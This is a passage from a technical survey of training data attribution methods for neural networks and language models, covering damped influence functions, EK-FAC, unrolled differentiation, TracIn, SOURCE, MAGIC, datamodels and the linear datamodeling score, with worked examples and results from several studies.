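The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that $H$ has an inverse. Deep networks break all three assumptions. They often have more parameters than examples, so many parameter settings fit the data equally well. The curvature is zero along the flat directions between these settings, so $H$ has no inverse. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where the loss may curve downward in some directions.

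Researchers make two changes to get a usable formula. They replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses, this curvature is never negative. They also add a constant $\lambda$, the damping, to the curvature in every direction:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

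Here $\theta_s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the formula now multiplies by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier barely changes where the curvature is 10. Where the curvature is 0.001, it falls from 1,000 to 9.9. In a perfectly flat direction, it is 10 instead of infinite.

These changes do more than make the calculation possible, because they also change the question. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the damped formula gives the first-order response of a different training problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

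$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta_s)\big) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

The losses are now averaged over $N$ examples, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. The network's output for example $i$ is $y_i$, and $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the change in loss minus its linear part:

$$D_i(y, y') = L_i(y) - L_i(y') - \nabla L_i(y')\cdot(y-y')$$

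For the usual language-model loss, minimizing the first term amounts to training the network on its own current predictions. The full objective is therefore to fit $z$ a little less while keeping every other prediction as it is and staying close to the current parameters. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the current parameters are the best solution, even if training stopped early.

Bae and colleagues argue that measuring the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is often more useful than measuring the effect of retraining. If someone removes an example from a half-trained network's training set and then trains the network to convergence, most of the change comes from the extra training. The researchers divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three come from the difference between the PBRF and retraining, and two come from errors in estimating the PBRF. The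 first three were larger on every task they tried. In five small image classifiers, correlations between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but the estimates had no consistent relation to the results of retraining from scratch. The PBRF remains in use as a reference, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends it to groups of examples.

A damped influence function can estimate which passages now support a "French" direction, meaning that the finished network would encode French less strongly if those passages counted less. But it can't identify passages that caused the direction to form at step 1,000 and made no difference afterwards, which seriously limits its use for explaining where a feature came from. For the same reason, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect the method to miss the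 formation of complex circuits.

### EK-FAC step by step

For a model with a billion parameters, $G$ has $10^{18}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that need only the product of $G$ with a vector, not the matrix itself. But each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of products for every quantity $f$. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert.

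EK-FAC starts from the fact that, for a language model's loss, $G$ equals the average of $\nabla\nabla^\top$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient of the log-probability of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Its first approximation is to ignore all interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $s = Wa$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $s$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g a^\top$. Every entry of the layer's matrix is therefore an average of a product of two input activations and two output gradients. EK-FAC next treats activations and gradients as independent, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

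$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying the whole of $S$ by each entry of $A$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, $G_{\text{layer}}$ has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 17 million.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output. On half the tokens the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0, and on the other half the activation is 0 and the gradient is 2. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, which is always zero, so the true curvature is zero. But the squared activation and the squared gradient each average 2, and multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 4.

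EK-FAC corrects this with a further measurement. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ (the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$) define a set of directions for the weights, one for each pair of an input direction $q^A_j$ and an output direction $q^S_i$. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients:

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((q^S_i)^\top \nabla_W\, q^A_j\big)^2\Big]$$

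In the layer with one input and one output, this gives the correct value of zero. To multiply a gradient $V$ by the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates it into these directions, divides each entry by the curvature plus damping, and rotates it back:

$$(G_{\text{layer}}+\lambda I)^{-1}V \approx Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top$$

The division is entry by entry. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the average of $\Lambda$. They apply the inverse once to the gradient of $f$. After that, each training passage requires only its own gradient and a dot product with the result.

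On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slower iterative method did, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) later used EK-FAC to speed up an iterative method that corrects EK-FAC's errors.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, and treated the attention parameters as fixed. Their estimates therefore leave out the parameters that make an attention head an induction head. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that MLP parameters contribute proportionally more to influence estimates than attention parameters do on average, but this needn't hold for a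 quantity that an attention head computes.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models that are small and old by current standards, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They measured influence on the log-probability of a completion and searched at least 10 million training passages for most of their results.

In the smallest model, the most influential passages often had little in common with the prompt beyond a few words. For a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends, one of the smallest model's top passages came from a legal dispute about the clips that hold up an elevator. One of the largest model's top passages works out the average number of friends in a group of four girls. These examples were chosen by hand, and five passages for the smallest model that merely repeated words such as "add" were skipped, so the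 examples illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is.

A more systematic test used translations, although it covered only two prompts. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each prompt, then translated the prompts and completions into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated versions, but their influence grew with model size.

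Even the largest model was sensitive to word order. The most influential passages for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers wrote passages with the name first, those passages had almost no influence.

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, an influence score is the sum of one term per layer. Averaged over 50 prompts, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. But it was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

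The passages also differed by layer. For the completion "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for the lower and upper thirds of the network named the index. The top passage for the middle third discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without mentioning the index. This fits the common view that middle layers hold more abstract features, but the scores don't show which features a passage strengthened.

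Influence was unevenly distributed but rarely came mainly from a single source. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the prompt. In the largest model, across eight prompts, no passage had an influence above 1, so adding another copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by less than 1 nat. Many of the completions came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so the scores show what made such a completion likely in a pretrained model, not why the assistant produced it.

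### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to study whether models answer mathematical questions by recalling answers. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations.

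The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents.

A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. Such correlations appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not among factual questions. For most slope questions, documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, ranked in the top 0.002% by influence. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer.

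Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from many documents that demonstrate them. The rankings support this for simple problems of the same type, but nobody retrained the models without the influential documents. In the paper's removal test on fine-tuning data, however, removing the highest-ranked documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The influence scores also predict changes in the probability of an answer, not in the internal mechanism that produces it. A procedure shared across questions would presumably involve shared features, but Ruis and colleagues didn't look for them.

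Both models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the calculation treated fine-tuning as if it had no curvature of its own. Bao and colleagues derived a formula that includes both stages. Apart from the sign and a constant factor, it is

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" marks pretraining and "ft" fine-tuning. The first inverse to act, $H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}$, gives the example's effect on the pretrained parameters, and the second carries that effect through fine-tuning. The derivation assumes that the fine-tuned parameters stay close to the pretrained ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

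### Unrolling the training run

An influence function uses only the final parameters, so it gives a passage the same score whether the passage came first or last in training. Unrolling accounts for order by following a change through the later training steps.

Suppose that each step uses one example, and that step $s$ used $z$. Skipping that step leaves the parameters different by

$$\Delta_{s+1} = \eta_s\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

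because the step would have subtracted this amount. At the next step, both runs use the same example, but from slightly different parameters. To first order, their gradients differ by $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. Subtracting the two updates gives

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t - \eta_t H_t\Delta_t = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t$$

Repeating this until the end of training gives the effect on $f$:

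$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\eta_s\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

with later steps multiplying on the left. If a step averages over a batch of $B$ examples, removing one of them adds back only $1/B$ as much.

Take the one-parameter model again, now starting at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. It trains first on the number 6 and then on 2. The first gradient is −6, so $w$ rises to 0.6. The second is $0.6-2 = -1.4$, so $w$ ends at 0.74. If training skips the first step, $w$ is still 0 when the second example arrives, and it ends at 0.20. Skipping the first example has therefore changed the result by −0.54. Unrolling predicts exactly this:

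$$(1-0.1\times1)\times0.1\times(-6) = -0.54$$

A plain product of gradients gives −0.60 because it omits the factor of 0.9, which accounts for the second step partly making up for the missing first one. Each further step multiplies the true effect by 0.9 again, so after 44 later steps less than 1% of the original 0.60 is left, while the plain product would still be −0.60.

In a real network, how long an effect lasts depends on its direction. Later training soon erases an effect in a direction of high curvature, while one in a flat direction persists. If the loss curves downward, the factor is greater than 1 and the effect grows. This happens at the start of training in the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, where small weights grow exponentially. An example that slightly changes a feature early in training can therefore have an eventual effect much larger than its immediate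 one.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW's running averages carry a change forward separately from the parameters, and its scaling makes the update a nonlinear function of the gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that tracks the parameters and both running averages together. Its estimates were closer to the measured effects of removing examples in all four of the paper's settings.

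### TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC

Following every step of a long run is expensive, so methods differ in how much of the product they keep. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, drops it entirely. Whenever the network trains on $z$, TracIn estimates how much that step changed $f$ at the time:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t\,:\,z\text{ used}} \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

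The practical version evaluates the gradients only at saved checkpoints. A positive score means training on $z$ lowered $f$, which is an improvement when $f$ is a loss.

TracIn divides the result of training among the training examples. In the one-parameter model, taking $f = w$, it attributes 0.60 of the final value to the first example and 0.14 to the second, which add up to the full 0.74. Removing each example on its own lowers $w$ by 0.54 and 0.14, which add up to only 0.68. Rofin and colleagues' integrated influence is a similar sum, taken over routes through the network instead of training examples. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, TracIn's credits add up this way only if each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent, which is unrealistic for modern networks.

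SOURCE keeps the product but simplifies it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into a few segments and treat the curvature, the example's gradient and the learning rate as constant within each. If a segment has $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the total effect of an example that may appear at any of them, along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, is proportional to

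$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^k \approx \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

Each later segment multiplies the effect by its own factor $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. In practice, the method estimates the curvature with EK-FAC at a few checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments).

This formula also explains damping. Where the curvature is high, it approaches $1/\sigma$, as in an undamped influence function. Where the curvature is close to zero, it approaches $\eta K$, because the example's pushes simply add up. The damped multiplier $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ behaves in much the same way if

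$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta K}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.1. Both expressions then give 10 in a flat direction and about 0.1 where the curvature is 10. They differ most in between, giving 6.3 and 5 at a curvature of 0.1. A damped influence function therefore roughly matches unrolling that treats the whole run as one segment. The damping represents the limited time that training had to move along flat directions.

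SOURCE can distinguish an early example from a late one, but it can't represent an early example's effect growing over later training. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative, so the factor $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ is never greater than 1. For features that emerge through runaway growth, the missing growth may be the most important part of the product.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of $f$ with respect to every example's weight by backpropagating through the entire training run, including the optimizer's running averages. The calculation starts at the end of training with $\nabla f(\theta_T)$. At each step, it computes how the examples in that batch affected $f$, then propagates the gradient back to the previous step.

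In the one-parameter model with $f = w$, one backward pass gives the influence of both examples. The gradient at the end is 1, and the second step moved $w$ by 0.14, so the second example's influence is 0.14. Carrying the gradient back through that step multiplies it by 0.9. The first step moved $w$ by 0.60, so the first example's influence is $0.9\times0.60 = 0.54$.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of space. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, the algorithm behind MAGIC saves only a few checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them when it needs the rest. Each new quantity $f$ requires another backward pass, but the result can be used to estimate the effect of any removal. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, researchers add up their individual influences, as *Data Attribution via Sketched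 Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes.

An exact derivative still gives only a linear prediction. MAGIC would predict a change of −0.68 from removing both examples, while the true change is −0.74. Ilyas and Engstrom also require training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training setups don't meet this requirement, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that the validity of the estimates depends on the training recipe.

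One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation. The method then attributes nothing to the examples used in those steps. That may not matter for a model's final loss, but it would leave out part of the history of any feature that starts to form early.

MAGIC also keeps the random starting values and data order fixed, so it predicts how this particular network would have turned out with different training data. This is useful for studying a single feature or attention head, which may have no exact counterpart in another run. Averaging over several runs would show how the data affect networks of this kind in general.

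### Learning the effects from many training runs

Another approach avoids derivatives of the training process by retraining many times. Researchers train networks on random subsets of the data, measure $f$ in each, and fit a linear regression that predicts $f$ from which examples were present:

$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

This regression is called a datamodel, and $\tau_i$ estimates the average effect of including example $i$. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, fitting $w$ to each pair gives 1.5, 3.5 and 4. With $b = 0$, the effects 0.5, 1 and 3 reproduce all three results exactly.

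A datamodel estimates effects from real training runs, so it needs no assumptions about curvature or convergence. But it takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). TRAK instead treats a trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. It shortens each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and calculates influence in the much smaller space. Averaging over a few networks makes the scores less dependent on any one of them. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), for example, used three networks of each size and projected gradients down to 15,360 numbers to score 80 million training examples.

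Datamodels are harder to apply to features than to losses because each network in the regression starts from different random values or is trained on different data, and may encode the same property along a different direction. A fixed probe would then give meaningless readings in most of the networks. Researchers would have to measure something comparable across them, such as the accuracy of a new probe fitted to each network or the highest prefix-matching score among its attention heads.

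## Do the estimates predict what happens when data are removed?

An attribution score predicts how training without some of the data would have changed the model. For small models, researchers can check the prediction by retraining without those data.

In the most direct test, researchers repeat a recorded run with the same starting values and the same batches, but leave one example out of one step. The resulting change in the final loss is that example's true effect. They do this for perhaps 50 or 200 examples and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the two orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

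A more common test removes many examples at once. Researchers train on random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the data, measure the result $f(S_j)$ for each, and compare it with the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The rank correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation over } j \text{ of } \Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i,\;\; f(S_j)\Big)$$

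For the model that fits one parameter to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the influence function predicts that removing them one at a time will change the parameter by 0.67, 0.33 and −1. The true changes are 1, 0.5 and −1.5. The LDS is 1, the maximum, because the predictions are in the right order, even though each is a third too small in magnitude.

The LDS also does not measure joint effects that a sum of scores cannot express. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the result is 1 if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The groups play equal roles, so they get equal scores, and the predicted result is the same for every pair. But the actual result is 1 for groups 1 and 3 and 0 for groups 1 and 2. Removing any single group from the full set leaves the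 result at 1. Any skill that needs two ingredients, each available from several sources, would behave like this.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers remove half of the data and others remove 1%. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS falls as the share removed grows, since a linear estimate is accurate only when the training set is close to the full dataset.

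### How much do two identical runs differ?

If researchers train twice on the same data with different random seeds, the results differ, and this noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for an ordinary correlation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

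Here $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. With $\lambda$ that high, a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two pretrained language models they fine-tuned, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, probably because all the runs started from the same pretrained parameters.

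These figures are for removing half the data. Removing a single example has a far smaller effect, but the noise is not much smaller. As a rough illustration, suppose the effects of the 50,000 photographs add up and are similar in size, some positive and some negative. With $\lambda = 3.43$, the noise between runs would be about 200 times as large as the effect of one photograph. Averaging over $R$ runs divides the noise by $\sqrt R$, so it would take about 43,000 runs just to reduce the noise to the size of that effect. Some photographs surely matter much more than average, but for most photographs a claim like "this example made the network better at recognizing cats" is practically untestable if it refers to training in general.

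Even the subset test typically takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). Vary and colleagues need fewer because they estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. They reproduced the usual five-run LDS with a half to a fifth as many runs.

Some low scores come mostly from errors in the estimates rather than from noise. When Vary and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model, EK-FAC influence functions averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.464. With five runs per subset and $\lambda = 0.39$, noise would lower a perfect score only to about 0.96.

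Fixing the seed and the data order removes nearly all the noise, which makes it possible again to test the effect of removing a single example, but the result applies only to one particular training run.

### A formula for the wrong optimizer

Deng and colleagues used this kind of test, leaving one example out of one step, to find out why unrolling goes wrong. They distinguish three sources of error: the formula may not match the way the network was trained, it uses a first-order approximation, and computers round numbers and don't always repeat a calculation exactly. This numerical error, which also affects the retrained network, was small.

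The most important mismatch was the optimizer, because most unrolling formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW. Suppose one parameter usually has gradients of about 1 and another of about 0.01. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so a training example moves both parameters about equally far. An SGD formula would give the first parameter a movement a hundred times as large as the second's. It would also get the timing wrong, because AdamW averages gradients over time. With a typical setting, only a tenth of an example's gradient acts at its own step, and the rest acts over the steps that follow.

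Their correction, AdamW-influence, follows AdamW's two running averages, $m$ for gradients and $v$ for squared gradients, along with the parameters $\theta$. As in the SGD formula, the gradients at later steps differ by about $H_t\Delta\theta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian. The differences in the running averages are then

$$\Delta m_t = \beta_1\,\Delta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,H_t\Delta\theta_t$$

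$$\Delta v_t = \beta_2\,\Delta v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot H_t\Delta\theta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the batch gradient, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. AdamW's update rule turns these differences into the next $\Delta\theta$.

The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects for networks trained with AdamW.

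| Network | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifier with SGD instead, the ranking reversed. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047. So the better formula is the one that matches the optimizer.

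### Why early examples are the hardest

Even with the right formula, the estimates are poor at high learning rates. The term $H_t\Delta\theta_t$ treats the gradient as changing in a straight line between the two runs. For each parameter, the resulting error at one step is roughly

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_t}} + \frac{(H_t\Delta\theta_t)^2}{v_t}\right)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The first part arises because the curvature of the loss changes from place to place, and the second because AdamW divides by the size of past gradients. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step directly, and it also tends to push the two runs further apart. Later steps carry each error forward and add new ones, so an example from early in training accumulates the most. In two small digit classifiers, errors predicted in this way had a rank correlation of 0.83 to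 0.89 with the real ones. For examples from the last few steps, the estimates ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

In the GPT-2 runs, the errors built up quickly at the higher learning rate. With 512 passages of 256 tokens, training took 48 steps, and AdamW-influence scored 0.672 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Doubling the number of passages doubled the steps to 96 and lowered the score to 0.327. At $10^{-5}$, the same change lowered the score only from 0.810 to 0.785.

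All the runs in the table are shorter than 100 steps. Some features in Pythia start to form around step 1,000, and estimating what caused them would require tracking the effect of a small change through more than 140,000 further steps.

### A model that learns arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* tested attribution while a model was acquiring a skill. The researchers trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

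- worked examples, which solve a two-step problem in the same format as the test
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which explain a calculation in words
- code traces, which carry it out in lines of code

The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The training data contained two-step problems with the operations in other orders, such as multiplying and then adding, but never in this one. The larger model learned to solve all 200 problems, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

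The researchers used MAGIC, the method that backpropagates through training, to score each block of 512 tokens. This failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps because the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step it passed back through. At 0.4%, the growth compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, while the largest standard single-precision number is about $3\times10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the blocks had no finite score.

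The overflow is a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that such large derivatives can't describe what happens when a whole block is removed. The largest finite score was about $5\times10^{30}$, and no block can change a loss of a few nats by that much. Such a derivative may still be correct for an extremely small change in a block's weight.

Limiting the size of the gradient as it was propagated backward made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another, and neither differed significantly from zero. Each LDS was computed from only 12 retrained models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

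The researchers then tested the scores over short windows of training. They continued training from a saved checkpoint for 100 steps on new text and calculated scores for those steps only. They then went back to the checkpoint 48 times and repeated the window, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks. They did this for the larger model at four stages of training.

| Stage | Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
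|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows of this model where the researchers tried it, so the estimates need to follow the steps in between. They are weakest just as the skill appears, which is when they would be most useful. This may be because the model changes quickly at that point, but all four windows come from one training run.

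The estimates predicted poorly over longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. The LDS was also lower with small batches, but these usually came with more steps, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

The estimates accurately predict very small effects. Before the skill appeared, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by less than 0.1%. Within a window, accuracy changed by at most seven problems out of 200. The tests therefore confirm which blocks slightly raised or lowered the loss, but they don't show which blocks gave the model the skill.

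### Blocks that help and harm

The ranking of individual blocks applied only to the run that produced it. When the researchers trained on the same blocks with a different batch size or optimizer, the correlation between the two runs' rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave similar results, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

The kind of data mattered in much the same way from run to run. Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented by almost the same factor among the 5% of blocks that helped most and the 5% that did most harm.

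This is possible because both ends of a ranking depend on how widely scores vary. Suppose the scores of web text and worked examples both follow bell curves centered on zero, but the scores of worked examples spread three times as widely. About 16% of worked examples would then score more than three web-text standard deviations from zero on the helpful side, and another 16% on the harmful side, compared with about 0.1% of web text on each side. The test loss would be highly sensitive to worked examples, although the average worked example would neither help nor harm. In the real data, each family's average score was also small, and its sign changed from one window to another.

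To test how the model depends on each family, the researchers deleted whole families. For each deletion, they started from the checkpoint where the skill was just appearing, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes, using three seeds. The table also shows how over-represented each family was at each end of the ranking, where 1 is the share expected by chance.

| Removed | Most helpful 5% | Most harmful 5% | Problems solved afterwards (of 200) |
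|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Part of the web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Without worked examples in the training data, the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it had solved before. Adding up the scores of all the worked examples could not reliably have predicted this, because their average is close to zero. Sensitivity was a better predictor, ranking the four arithmetic families in the same order as the damage from deleting them. But with only four families, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

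The collapse may have more to do with format than with arithmetic, because worked examples are the only family written like the test and the models depend heavily on format. Those trained on arithmetic solved up to 99% of simpler benchmark problems in familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Removing primitive facts gives cleaner evidence, because they don't share the test's format and the model still solved 22 fewer problems without them. The gain from removing web text is ambiguous, because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

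### Removing an example or rewriting it

Outside short windows, removing high-scoring examples often does little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn during fine-tuning to decline unanswerable questions, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to estimate which 2.5% of training examples most encourage declining and which 2.5% most discourage it. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples or doubling their weight.

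Both changes had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't help either. These results are less favorable than those from the removal test by Ruis and colleagues.

Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect. When Luo and colleagues replaced the answers with polite refusals to guess, the share of unanswerable questions that the largest model declined rose from 47% to 60% or 63%, depending on which end of the ranking they rewrote. Rewriting the same number of random examples raised it to 50%. Ranking by influence therefore identified questions that matter for the behavior, even though the scores didn't predict the effect of deletion. This may be because many other examples teach the same thing, so deleting a few changes little, while rewriting them introduces a signal that the rest of the data lack.

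The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, the largest model scored 0.841 after normal fine-tuning and 0.825 when the examples estimated to encourage refusal most were deleted. Doubling the weight of the examples estimated to discourage refusal raised the score to 0.863, although it was predicted to fall. Rewriting the encouraging examples so that their responses complied with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

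Luo and colleagues also tried choosing training examples by a feature inside the model instead of by influence. They trained a probe to find a direction for "this question is unanswerable" and picked the examples that lay furthest along it. Many of these examples already declined to answer, which may be why rewriting them to encourage declining worked much less well than rewriting the influential ones. The influential examples lay further along the direction than average but were not the most extreme. So the examples in which a feature is strongest are not necessarily the best ones to change to alter the behavior.

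### When the learner affects its own data

In the cases so far, removing an example leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage in training language models, the model generates much of its own data by acting and receiving rewards, so removing an early example also changes the data that come later.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) argues that "the effect of this example" can mean two things when a learner's choices determine what data it sees next. Suppose a learner plays a slot machine that pays nothing, so it switches to a second machine, which pays well. We can remove the update from the first loss and replay the learner's recorded choices. The learner then still plays the second machine and learns that it pays, so the first loss seems unimportant. Or we can remove the update and let the learner choose again. It may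 then stay with the first machine and never discover the better one.

To first order, the effect when the learner chooses again is

$$\text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

where $c$ is a possible continuation of the data, $\dot Q(c)$ is how fast its probability changes with the weight of the example, and $F(c)$ is how well the learner ends up performing after it. If giving an example full weight makes a continuation that ends at 0.9 more likely by 10 percentage points, at the expense of one that ends at 0.5, the second term adds about 0.04.

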